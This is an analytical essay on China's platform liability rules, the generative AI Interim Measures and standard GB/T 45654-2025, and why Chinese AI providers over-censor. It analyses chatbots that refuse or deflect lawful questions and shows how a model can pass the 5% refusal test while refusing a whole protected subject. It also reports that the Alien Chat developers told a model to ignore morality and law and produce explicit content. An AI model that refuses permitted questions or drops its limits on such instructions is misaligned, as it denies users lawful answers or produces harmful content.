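# How China's platform liability rules lead AI providers to over-censor

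## Background: why Chinese platforms answer for what users post

Chinese law holds companies that run online services responsible to the state for the content on them. Officials developed this duty for websites and social media long before 2023, when regulators began applying a similar one to companies that offer generative AI to the public. One explanation for the caution of Chinese chatbots is that this duty, combined with penalties that companies find hard to predict, leads AI providers to withhold more than the written rules require.

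Chinese platforms have a duty called 主体责任, translated as "primary responsibility" or "main responsibility". They must monitor and control what people post on their services without waiting for a complaint or a court order. If a company fails to do this, the regulator can punish it as well as the person who wrote the post.

### How the doctrine grew

The oldest of these rules is the *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), a regulation on internet information services that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in September of that year. Article 15 lists nine kinds of content that no service may produce or spread, including opposition to the principles of the constitution, pornography and slander. Under Article 16, in the English text of China Daily's *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures* (2019), a company that discovers material which "clearly falls within the scope" of that list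 must stop transmitting it at once, keep the records and report it to the authorities. A company that fails to do this can lose its permit.

In *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, Jufang Wang interprets Article 16 as a duty to monitor. The article's wording is milder, since the duty begins only when a company discovers a clear violation. But another article requires services to ensure that the information they provide is lawful, which is hard to do without monitoring it.

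Officials more openly held companies responsible for content once platforms had become the main way people got news. Wang dates this change to about 2015. The best-known statement of this responsibility is in Xi (2016), *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*, which says that in managing online information, "websites have the main responsibility" and government departments must strengthen their supervision. (Wang renders "websites" as "Internet companies", which is broader than the Chinese word.) In the same passage, Xi warned against an old cycle in which loose rules bring chaos and tight management stifles what it manages, so the leadership acknowledged the risk of over-control from the start.

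According to Wang, every relevant content regulation since 2017 has repeated the phrase. One example is the regulation on public accounts, which let users publish to a general audience. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, first issued it in 2017. Article 6 of the current version, the *Administrative Provisions on the Information Services Provided through Official Accounts* (2021), requires a platform to "perform the primary responsibility" for managing both the content and the accounts, in AppInChina's translation.

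On 15 September 2021 the CAC issued a guideline devoted to the doctrine. Chinascope's *China Stepped up Control of Web Contents* describes ten tasks in it, including writing community rules, cataloguing illegal and unhealthy conduct, and widening the scope of human review. The guideline goes further than the earlier texts by making platforms responsible for what users end up seeing and by directing companies to treat the duty as a project for the chief executive.

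In July 2023 the CAC made platforms primarily responsible for vetting "self-media", independent accounts without government affiliation or approval (Caixin, *China Strengthens Rules for 'Self' Media*, 2023). In May 2026 five agencies adopted rules on content distribution services (Digital Policy Alert, *State Internet Information Office adopted regulations on management of internet information content*, 2026). Two months later the CAC published a draft law that would require service providers to prevent the spread of cyberbullying (Du, *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan*, 2026).

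### The regulator, and why it needs the companies

The CAC is a single office with both a Party name and a state name. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an office that the State Council set up in May 2011 within the joint Party-state propaganda system. In August 2014 the State Council gave it authority over online content and enforcement. Since at least 2018 it has been directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee. It publishes neither its internal structure nor its budget, and in 2022 its director was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Companies therefore answer to a body that also helps decide what the Party wants the public to hear, and they can see little of how it makes decisions.

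Below the CAC, local cyberspace offices do the same work in their own regions, but they are weaker than an outsider might expect. For *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, Zhang, Xu and Liu did fieldwork and interviews at a county office in east China and found it short of technology and power. Batke and Edelson recount in *I. Meatspace* that local staff flag unwelcome posts one at a time through the same "report" page that any user sees. Some of those posts made fun of a new mayor's clothes, and neither the CAC nor the platform cared about them.

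China had 700 million people online in 2016, by Xi's figure, and offices like these cannot read everything they write. Batke and Edelson argue that Beijing knows its limits and outsources the censorship of domestic content to private companies. Ownership probably also matters. A Chinese newspaper or broadcaster has a sponsor, such as a party department or a state-owned enterprise, which carries ultimate responsibility for what it publishes. The big social media platforms are private and, as Wang points out, need no such sponsor. Primary responsibility in effect makes the company answer for what appears on its platform, as a sponsor would.

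The Party treats control of the internet as a matter of its own survival. In a 2026 essay on internet governance, Xi repeated an old warning that the Party cannot expect to govern for long if it cannot handle the internet, as KBC reported in *China removes 500,000 microdramas in AI-Fueled content crackdown*.

### Banned, harmful and encouraged content

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since 1 March 2020, list eleven kinds of banned content and nine kinds of harmful content ("adverse" in the English translation). They also list seven kinds that the state encourages, such as material that publicises Party policy or economic achievements.

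Some of the banned items are fairly definite, such as pornography, gambling and incitement to crime. Others are very loose. Content may not harm "the honor or interests of the State" or consist of "spreading rumors and disturbing the economic and social order". The harmful list includes "improperly commenting on natural disasters, major accidents or other disasters", so after a flood a moderator has to guess which comments an official will later find improper. The list ends with "any other content that has an adverse impact on cyber ecology", which could cover anything. Batke and Edelson note that Beijing and the companies seldom explain in advance what an item such as endangering national security covers.

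On a first reading, the first two lists carry different duties. A platform must not spread banned content. It must "prevent and reject" harmful content and keep it off home pages, trending lists, pop-up windows and other prominent places. That last rule would have little point if harmful content had to disappear everywhere. But Article 10 blurs this distinction by requiring a platform that discovers material from either list to deal with it immediately in accordance with the law, keep the records and report it. Article 10 also omits the word "clearly", which limits the same duty in the 2000 regulation.

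Platforms also blur the line between illegal, harmful and merely undesirable content. The legal scholar Baiyang Xiao reports that their house rules prohibit all three and explain the law's vague terms with even vaguer ones.

### What a platform has to do

A Chinese platform's first duty is to monitor what users post. Article 9 of the 2020 provisions requires it to have systems for reviewing posts and comments, inspecting content in real time and handling emergencies. According to Xiao, companies must also employ trained people to review what users upload, because filters alone do not satisfy the law. American and European law impose no general duty to monitor.

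A platform that carries news also needs a licence and an editor-in-chief. The post comes from newspapers, as does the idea that one named person answers for everything published. The legal basis is the *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017, translated by DigiChina), and the 2021 guideline extends the editor's review to all of a platform's products.

Users must register under their real identity before they post, although they can still display a nickname. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog steps up regulation on online platform operators* (2021) highlights strict enforcement of this rule as a main demand of the guideline. Real-name registration lets the police find the author of a post, but the platform is still responsible for carrying the post.

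Platforms also keep a credit record for each account, restrict the services open to offenders, and blacklist the worst so that they cannot come back under another name. They classify accounts by subject and number of followers, and must more closely monitor those that write about politics. An account can therefore attract heavier scrutiny because of its topic and reach before its owner has broken any rule. A related concern about reach is why platforms whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment before launching new technology. AI providers now face that assessment too.

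The CAC periodically runs campaigns to make companies moderate more strictly. In September 2026 it announced that a campaign against illegal AI-generated material had removed more than 5.61 million posts. Douyin, Weibo, Tencent and Baidu were among the platforms that tightened their moderation algorithms, according to the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *В Китае провели масштабную зачистку интернета от опасного ИИ-контента* (2026).

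### Liable to whom?

Legal systems differ in when they hold a platform liable for a user's post. Wang takes over a scheme of three models from Rebecca MacKinnon and colleagues, who published it in 2015:

- Broad immunity, the American model. The platform is not liable for what users post, with a few exceptions such as sex trafficking.
- Conditional liability, the model of the European Union and many other countries. The platform keeps its immunity if it takes illegal content down once it actually knows about it.
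- Strict liability, where MacKinnon and colleagues put China. The platform answers for illegal content whether or not it knew.

Wang thinks the third label can mislead, because a platform's liability depends on who is pursuing it. Chinese platforms may be strictly liable to regulators for hosting some kinds of banned content, especially politically sensitive posts. But they are only conditionally liable to a private person whom a post has injured. Under the Civil Code, a platform owes that person no damages if it acts promptly once notified. For example, someone slandered by a neighbour's post normally has to notify the platform before it owes anything, whereas the platform has to find politically sensitive posts without being notified.

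Xiao draws the same line between public law, which obliges platforms to monitor, and private law, which exempts them from any general duty to do so. China's Supreme People's Court has told judges not to find a platform at fault merely for failing to search for infringements. In practice, courts have not always kept the two separate. Some have treated a failure to monitor under public law as a breach of the duty of care owed to the injured person. Others have reasoned that a platform that does monitor ought to know what is on its service, and have treated that knowledge as a reason to find it liable.

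Even for liability to regulators, "strict" slightly overstates the written rules, because platforms have to remove illegal content only once they discover it. In enforcement, however, Xiao finds that agencies tend to infer from the presence of an illegal post that the platform failed to monitor. The 2021 guideline encourages this reasoning by making platforms responsible for what users end up seeing. Chinese platforms are therefore close to strictly liable to the state for politically sensitive content, while Wang's correction holds for most other content.

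### Over-censorship and collateral censorship

Over-censorship means withholding content that the written rules (published laws, regulations and national standards) do not require a company to withhold. In the flood example, a platform that deletes a joke about the victims is applying the harmful list. It over-censors if it deletes every post about the flood, including eyewitness accounts, because its moderators cannot tell which ones an official will call improper.

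Collateral censorship occurs when a company that stands between a speaker and an audience suppresses the speaker's words because it fears being punished for them. For example, a platform might delete an eyewitness's post to make itself a little safer, even though no official has objected to the post.

Platforms that delete more than the written rules require often do so because they are liable, but not always. A platform may also delete too much for commercial reasons or because officials have privately told it to, and outsiders can't tell a deletion made on private orders from one made out of caution. The argument about AI providers holds only if they withhold more than the written rules require and do so because they are liable.

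Vague rules make the first part hard to establish. If harming the honour of the State can mean almost anything, a company can defend almost any deletion as compliance. An observer can establish it with confidence only where a rule is fairly definite or protects the content. Some written rules do protect content. Article 22 of the 2020 provisions forbids platforms to infringe other people's lawful rights by deleting information, and the 2021 guideline requires platforms to apply their community rules without selective enforcement or sanctions beyond the rules' scope.

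## What the written rules require of an AI provider

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public works mainly from two documents. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a regulation that the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, states the requirements in general terms. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, turns them into tests with pass marks. Newer rules cover narrower matters such as labelling and human-like chatbots, but the law firm Han Kun (2026) still lists the Interim Measures among the main AI rules in force. According to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, China had no general AI law as of July 2026, when its planning agency promised to speed up drafting one.

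### The Interim Measures

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. In the English text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, Article 22 also counts a company as a provider if it only sells access to its model through a programming interface. Laboratories and firms that do not offer the technology to the public are exempt.

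Article 4 contains the content rules. Providers and users must uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes democracy, freedom and patriotism. In the official Chinese text, they also "must not generate" (不得生成) several kinds of content, though the verb is missing from the English translation. The list covers:

- incitement to subvert the state, overthrow the socialist system or split the country
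- material that endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image
- promotion of terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred
- violence and obscenity
- "fake and harmful information"

The list ends by describing all of this as content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. Read strictly, Article 4 therefore bans nothing new, and an official who objected to an answer would have to find the prohibition in another law or regulation. The State Council's 2000 regulation would qualify, but the CAC's 2020 list of merely harmful content probably would not, because it comes from a rule that ranks below administrative regulations. The strict reading may not protect providers much in practice. *AI in Chains*, a 2023 commentary by Qi, points out that the government treats a wide range of content as false or harmful, so providers have to censor it whether or not that is technically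 feasible.

Article 4 is also stricter about political content than about discrimination or inaccuracy. The political items are unqualified, but a provider only has to take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination and make answers more accurate, so one that tried hard and failed at either has arguably complied.

Article 9 holds providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". The term comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2020 provisions, which have a separate chapter on producers. Before 2023 it referred to people and organisations that made or posted content, and no earlier Chinese regulation had applied it to an AI service.

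Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. If a user is doing something illegal with the service, the provider must take measures ranging from a warning to ending the user's service, keep the records and report the activity.

Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Qi expected officials to interpret the phrase so broadly that practically every public chatbot would have to file, and the numbers since then are consistent with that. From April 2024 to the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services completed national filing, 446 of them in 2025, according to *China's generative AI registry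 expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026). Over the same period, another 435 applications and functions went through a separate registration that local regulators run for products built on models already on file.

Article 21 of the Measures has few penalties of its own. Regulators punish providers under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law or another applicable law. Where those laws don't cover the violation, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The public security and criminal laws also apply. A provider therefore can't tell from the Measures alone what penalty a bad answer would bring.

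### From draft to final text

The CAC had published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Comparing the draft with the final text shows which duties officials were willing to relax.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
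| In-house research and use | No exemption | Exempt |
| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Public order | Ban on content that may upset economic or social order | Ban on content that undermines social stability |
| National image | Not mentioned | Ban on content that endangers national interests or harms the nation's image |
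| Correcting the model | Within three months, for any output that breaches the Measures | No deadline, and only for illegal content, but the provider must report it |
| Misbehaving users | Suspend or cut off those who break the law, business ethics or social virtue | Act against those who break the law, with a warning as the mildest step |
| Assessment and filing | All public services | Services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
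| Penalties where other laws have none | Up to termination of the service, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to suspension of the service, with no fine |

Most of these changes made compliance easier. Every language model produces some falsehoods, so the draft's requirement that output be true and accurate would have put every provider in breach. The draft also banned false information outright. The final text bans 虚假有害信息, which AGORA translates as "fake and harmful information" and Qi as false *or* harmful information. If AGORA's translation is right, a harmless mistake doesn't break the rule.

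The final Measures loosened one political restriction in the draft but added others. The draft barred output containing "subversion of state power", whereas the final text bars only incitement to it, which should leave more room to discuss the history of revolutions. But officials also added prohibitions on harming the nation's image and interests, which are harder to define than anything they removed. In a question-and-answer notice on the Measures, officials described their approach as tolerant and prudent. The revisions support that description for technical failings, but much less clearly for political ones.

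### Why writing content is riskier than hosting it

Article 9 makes a company the producer of what its chatbot writes. Suppose a chatbot answers a question by saying that officials are hiding the number of deaths from a flood. No other person wrote that sentence, whereas if someone had posted it on social media, the platform would only have carried it.

Article 4 of the Measures binds users as well as providers, but the penalties in Article 21 apply only to providers. Regulators therefore cannot use the Measures to punish a user whose question helped produce an answer, although the user could still break another law, for example by publishing that answer.

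An AI provider has the duties of a host as well as those of a producer, because Article 14 closely resembles the rules for platforms. The duty to report is more awkward for an AI provider than for a platform, because the provider has to report its own product's output rather than a user's post.

Correcting a model is also harder than removing a post. A moderator can delete a post and block copies of it, but a model has no stored list of answers to delete from, and it may make the same claim to the next user in different words. Further training makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

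Three things narrow the gap between the two kinds of company. Article 9 makes providers responsible "in accordance with law", so the penalty must still come from another provision. Article 14 takes effect only once the provider discovers the content. A chatbot's answer also reaches only one reader at first, while a post can reach millions, but that reader can publish a screenshot, so it is unclear how much officials care about the difference.

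### What the standard tests

The Measures set no numerical limits on how often a model may fail. TC260, a committee on cybersecurity standards, set some in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the national standard, so at least some of the biggest providers know the text well.

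Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and largely repeat Article 4 of the Measures. Nine involve discrimination, five involve commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven involve harm to individuals, such as invasion of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which apply only to services where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as medical advice.

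Three tests apply to what the model produces:

| Test | Questions the provider needs | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe output | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of the risks |
| Questions to refuse | At least 500, covering the 17 core-values and discrimination risks | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | At least 500, covering 13 subjects | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

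The 90% rule is more lenient than it looks, because the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers. A model that produced banned content in 100 out of 1,000 answers would pass. Those 100 answers would still breach Article 4 of the Measures, which sets no percentage, and neither document excuses a provider because its model passed the test. The rule is stricter in one respect, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a provider can't rely entirely on a filter that catches bad answers afterwards.

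Providers also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they should update at least once a week. It must include at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each discrimination risk. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The standard recommends keywords as one method for cleaning training data and for checking what users type. A provider must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". The translators use "unhealthy" for the kind of content that the 2020 provisions call harmful.

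Providers should temporarily suspend access for a user who keeps entering such material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, providers choose the limit themselves and publish it.

### The duty to answer

Clause 5.2(d) of the standard requires a provider's model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce it to generate illegal and unhealthy information. In CSET's translation, the clause ends with "all other questions shall be answered."

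This rule makes over-censorship measurable because it definitely protects some questions from refusal. The word "obviously" (明显) qualifies both grounds for refusal, so the model should answer doubtful questions. An anxious company would instead refuse whenever it was unsure. "Extreme" is undefined, which leaves some room for argument, but the rule clearly protects a plain factual question about how China's legislature works.

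The bank of questions that a model should answer covers 13 subjects, including China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", the official term for people who died for the revolution or the country. These are the subjects a cautious company would most like its model to avoid. The standard calls for at least 20 questions on each subject, and the bank must cover every language that the service supports.

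The standard makes an exception for specialised models. A medical chatbot, for instance, can leave Chinese history out of its bank of questions to answer, but must then add the subject to its questions to refuse. Such a model follows the standard when it refuses to discuss the Qing dynasty, so this should not count as a false refusal.

The duty to answer does less to prevent deflection, where a model avoids the question without openly refusing. TC260-003 required other questions to be "answered normally". The 2025 standard drops the word "normally", and its Chinese wording is closer to "should be able to answer all of them". It also does not define a refusal. A model that responds to a hard question with a paragraph of official policy may therefore count as having answered it. Other clauses call for helpful output that fits what the user meant, but they set no pass mark outside the special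 services.

The older document may even have encouraged deflection. It required providers to check what users typed in every conversation "so as to guide the model to generate positive (积极正向) content". The 2025 standard has no such clause. If a Chinese model tested before November 2025 replied with a cheerful official statement, its provider may have been following the guidance of the time.

### How a model can pass while refusing a whole subject

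The 5% limit applies to the sample as a whole, not to each subject. Suppose an assessor draws 300 harmless questions, and 15 of them concern a sensitive subject, such as how China chooses its president. A model that refuses all 15 and answers the other 285 has a refusal rate of exactly 5%, so it passes even though it refused every harmless question on that subject.

The standard's own minimums make it quite possible for a model to refuse every question about China's political system and still pass. If 20 of the 500 questions in a bank concern that subject, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them (300 × 20/500). Refusing all 12 gives a refusal rate of 4%. The number will vary between samples, but a model that refused only these questions would pass about 19 times out of 20.

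A model that refuses to discuss two such subjects would normally fail, with about 24 refusals in 300, or 8%. But the bank can be larger than the minimum. If it has 1,000 questions and still only 20 on each subject, the expected number of refusals falls to 12 and the model passes. Whoever writes the questions therefore has much control over the result.

The provider usually writes the test questions. Under TC260-003 it had to build the question banks, and could carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it did the work in-house, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal side had to sign the report. The 2025 standard gives much the same instructions for building the banks and is addressed to providers, although regulators and outside assessors can also use it. Officials may also test the model with their own questions, which could reveal that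 a provider had set itself an easy test.

A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so refusing more will tend to help a model on the safe-output test as well as on the questions it should refuse. Of the three tests, only the 5% limit discourages refusals, and a model can meet it while still refusing questions on a few topics.

### How far the standard binds

Chinese national standards are either mandatory or recommended, as Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains. The "T" in GB/T stands for 推荐 (tuijian), "recommended", and a seller's catalogue entry lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as a recommended standard. The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, has no "T" and is mandatory, according to DS Avocats' *Issuance of the Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

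Some parts of the standard also carry less weight than others. The 90% rule and the duty to answer are in its main text. The keyword library, the question banks and the 95% and 5% thresholds are in Appendix B, which the Chinese text marks as informative (资料性), meaning it is for reference. Those items were in the main text of TC260-003. The duty to answer is therefore now part of a full national standard, but the numbers that give it force are reference material.

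Failing to meet a recommended standard is not in itself an offence. The standard gets its practical force from Article 17 of the Measures, since the introduction to the standard states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. TC260-003 was more explicit, requiring providers to submit their assessment report when they filed. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, called the security requirements of that period a "key reference" for companies seeking registration with the CAC. A provider that ignored the standard might therefore struggle to get its service on file.

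CSET (2025) considered it unclear how closely companies would follow the standards in the rush to release new models. It also noted that the standards body often withholds the full text of new safety standards for months. Officials issued GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025, but the text did not appear on the committee's website until 30 June.

### Three baselines

Whether a provider withholds "more than required" depends on what counts as the requirement. It could be at least three things: the wording of the law, the refusal rule in the standard, or what officials appear to want. For example, a user might ask why China abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and what critics said about it.

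An accurate answer doesn't incite subversion, and no item in Article 4 plainly covers it. But an official could decide that the critics' arguments harm the nation's image, so a company can defend a refusal as compliance, much as a platform can defend a deletion.

The refusal rule gives a much clearer result. The question is not obviously extreme and doesn't obviously induce illegal content, so the model should answer it, and refusing is a false refusal. This baseline is limited because it comes from a recommended standard with a 5% allowance, so one refusal doesn't show that a provider has failed the test. But a pattern of refusals on a protected subject shows that the provider is withholding what it should provide under clause 5.2(d), even if its overall refusal rate is low enough to pass.

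Officials' apparent preferences are the hardest to establish because they are mostly unwritten. CSET reads the standards as reflecting leaders' concern that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Enforcement announcements suggest similar priorities. According to Merits & Tree, the CAC reported in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against abuses in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed more than 6 million illegal items. The standard also directs providers to employ staff who keep up with national policy, which suggests that the published rules are incomplete.

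Lawyers' shorthand can also broaden a narrow rule in practice. In a client newsletter, the law firm Han Kun warns that providers face severe penalties if a model generates prohibited content, such as pornographic or "political" (涉政) content. Article 4 doesn't ban political content as such. The word is only shorthand, but a company that programmed its model to refuse everything political would refuse far more than the law requires.

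A provider that refuses to answer the question about term limits has departed from the standard, but it may have stayed within the law and may have done exactly what officials hoped.

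## What a provider stands to lose, and how far it can predict this

The Interim Measures leave most penalties for a bad answer to other laws. The sanctions range from a meeting with an official to a prison sentence. The most detailed public cases concern sexual content, and a provider can learn little from them about the penalties for a political answer.

### From a meeting to prison

The mildest sanction is a summons (约谈), a formal meeting at which a regulator tells a company's managers what to correct. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), lets provincial and national departments summon the head of a company whose network poses fairly significant security risks. The company must then make the changes the departments ask for. Regulators can also order a correction without a meeting, give a warning or publish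 a notice of criticism. These measures cost little directly, but publicity can alarm customers and investors.

Fines come next, on the company and sometimes on its managers personally.

Removal from app stores can hurt a small provider more than a fine, because the provider may have no other way to reach new users. Stores have their own reason to be strict, even without an order from regulators. Under Article 50, a store must stop distributing an app that it knows contains prohibited information, and a store that doesn't faces the same scale of fines as other companies that leave such content up. Around the beginning of August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred generative AI apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed permits.

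In more serious cases, regulators can suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke the company's permits or operating licence. A large company might survive the closure of its chatbot, but a start-up with one product probably would not. The last step is criminal prosecution, which the authorities have so far used against developers of sexual chatbots.

### The fines before and after 2026

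Until the end of 2025, the Cybersecurity Law capped the fine for failing to stop prohibited content at 500,000 yuan. Regulators could impose it only if the company refused to correct the problem or the circumstances were serious, such as repeated breaches, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

The fines against the social media company Weibo show how regulators used the old law. In December 2021 the CAC announced that Beijing's cyberspace office had penalised Weibo 44 times between January and November, for a total of 14.3 million yuan. The average was 325,000 yuan, though several fines reached the maximum. The office then fined Weibo another 3 million yuan, six times the ceiling for a single content violation. Regulators could evidently exceed the ceiling by counting several violations or by also using other laws. Even so, the 14.3 million yuan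 was only about a thousandth of Weibo's revenue that year.

The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 69 now sets three levels of penalty for a company that fails to stop prohibited content, delete it, keep records or report it:

| Circumstances | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on responsible staff (yuan) | Other penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | Optional, 50,000 to 500,000 | None | Order to correct, warning and notice of criticism |
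| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 | Regulators may suspend the business, close the site or app, or revoke permits or the licence |
| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million | Regulators must impose at least one of the measures in the row above |

The maximum fine is now about $1.5 million, which DLA Piper (2025) calculates is twenty times the old maximum. The change to the lowest penalties may matter more in practice, because a regulator can now fine a company for a first offence without waiting for it to refuse a correction. Responsibility also now extends to individuals, so a manager who approves a risky answer could personally owe up to 1 million yuan. On the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻 (2026), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences welcomed this extension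 and expected it to make staff more diligent.

Article 69 does not explain what makes an impact "exceptionally severe". Article 61, which covers security failures, uses a similar phrase but gives an example, critical infrastructure losing its main functions. A provider has no comparable example for a chatbot's answer.

It is also unclear how well Article 69 fits AI. The article punishes a company for failing to act on prohibited content it has discovered or for ignoring an official demand to stop, but not for merely producing the content. Article 71 leaves the publishing of prohibited information to other laws. On a close reading, a provider that promptly blocks a prohibited answer has not broken Article 69. But a model can repeat a blocked answer in new wording, and a regulator could then decide that the provider had failed to stop it.

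### Testing before release

A provider can lose money before it has any users, because failing the security assessment delays its launch.

In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials were testing models from large companies and start-ups, asking many questions about politically sensitive subjects and Xi. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said officials came to its office to run the test. The company failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, so its staff asked people at other companies what to do. Passing took "a bit of guessing and adjusting", and the process lasted months.

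This is one anonymous account from one company, and it predates the 2025 standard, but it is the most direct evidence that a provider could fail without learning exactly which answers were wrong. Staff who don't know which answers officials disliked have to change many others too, or copy a competitor whose model passed. Hundreds of services have completed filing, so the test is passable, but the public lists of successful filings do not show how many applicants failed or why.

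The police inspect models after filing. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published that year's results, which IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) summarises. More than 60% of the companies had problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data. The bureau described filing as an entry procedure and warned that it does not prove a model safe. Many companies that build products on another firm's model wrongly believed that the other firm's filing covered them.

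The bureau also found that most operators still concentrate their protective resources on making models "say fewer wrong things" (让模型少说错话) and neglect verifiable control over outputs and data. One would expect this if companies feared punishment for a bad answer more than for a data leak, but it does not show that they block lawful answers. The bureau gave no figures for how companies divide their resources.

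Some of the bureau's advice could encourage more refusals. It told companies to intercept high-risk requests and check the purpose of sensitive questions, which is hard to reconcile with the standard's requirement to answer doubtful questions. A provider has to satisfy both the police and the CAC, and may find it safest to follow whichever is stricter.

The police may also treat a company's own safety policy as evidence of mismanagement if the company cannot prove it followed the policy, according to 联合早报's report on the inspections, *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Staff therefore have a reason to record every block and review.

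### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC also punishes companies in bursts. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted unregistered products, face-swapping tools, poorly managed training data and missing labels, and the second targeted rumours, impersonation and sexual content. In June the CAC reported that during the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 items of content.

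In the first phase of the 2026 campaign alone, regulators dealt with about four times as many products. The number of removed items announced in September was slightly lower than July's, so it probably covers a later phase. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that regulators had also acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. None of these totals shows how many providers regulators punished for something a model wrote. Many of the items may have been users' posts, and "dealing with" a product can mean anything from a correction to a closure.

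The September announcement did name four large AI services, but it did not accuse their providers of breaking a rule. The CAC credited ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot with tightening their review of training data and output and improving their labelling. It did not disclose which answers the chatbots had stopped giving, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tighter review only caught more illegal material or also blocked lawful answers.

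Regional offices pursued different priorities. The Beijing office pushed platforms to detect new variants of banned material, while the Shanghai office had them audit themselves. The CAC's published examples included accounts that used AI to impersonate public figures, and sites whose AI characters produced sexually explicit material or other content harmful to children. A provider could learn from these examples that officials care about sexual chatbots, but not how to handle a question about presidential term limits.

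### Cases against AI services

The best-known political case predates the Interim Measures. ChatYuan, a chatbot from the Hangzhou start-up Yuanyu Intelligence, went offline in February 2023, soon after its launch. Users had shared screenshots in which it called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression and gave a gloomy account of China's economy. A notice in the app cited violations of laws, regulations and policies but did not point to any particular answer. The screenshots are a plausible reason for the suspension, but officials did not publicly confirm this link.

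In October 2023, shares in iFlytek, a large AI company, fell by the daily limit of 10% after a parent found an essay critical of Mao Zedong on one of its tablets for schoolchildren. The company's chairman said a third party had supplied the text, so an AI model probably didn't write it. The loss came from investors selling shares, and no regulator announced a fine. The case shows that political content can cost a company far more than the largest fine in the Cybersecurity Law, even when the company didn't write it.

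In cases about sexual content, the public can see more clearly what kind of output led officials to act and what they wanted done about it. In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app on which users chat with AI characters, after press reports that the characters produced vulgar content that could harm children. The office ordered the company to correct this immediately and review content more strictly.

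The most serious case is Alien Chat, a companion app that two developers launched in 2023. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that they connected it to language models from outside China without a security assessment or registration. They told the model it could produce explicit sexual content and ignore morality, ethics and law. In April 2024, users reported the app and police arrested the developers. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan in fees.

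The authorities examined 12,495 chat segments from a random sample of 150 paying users. They classed 3,618 segments, or 29%, as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit.

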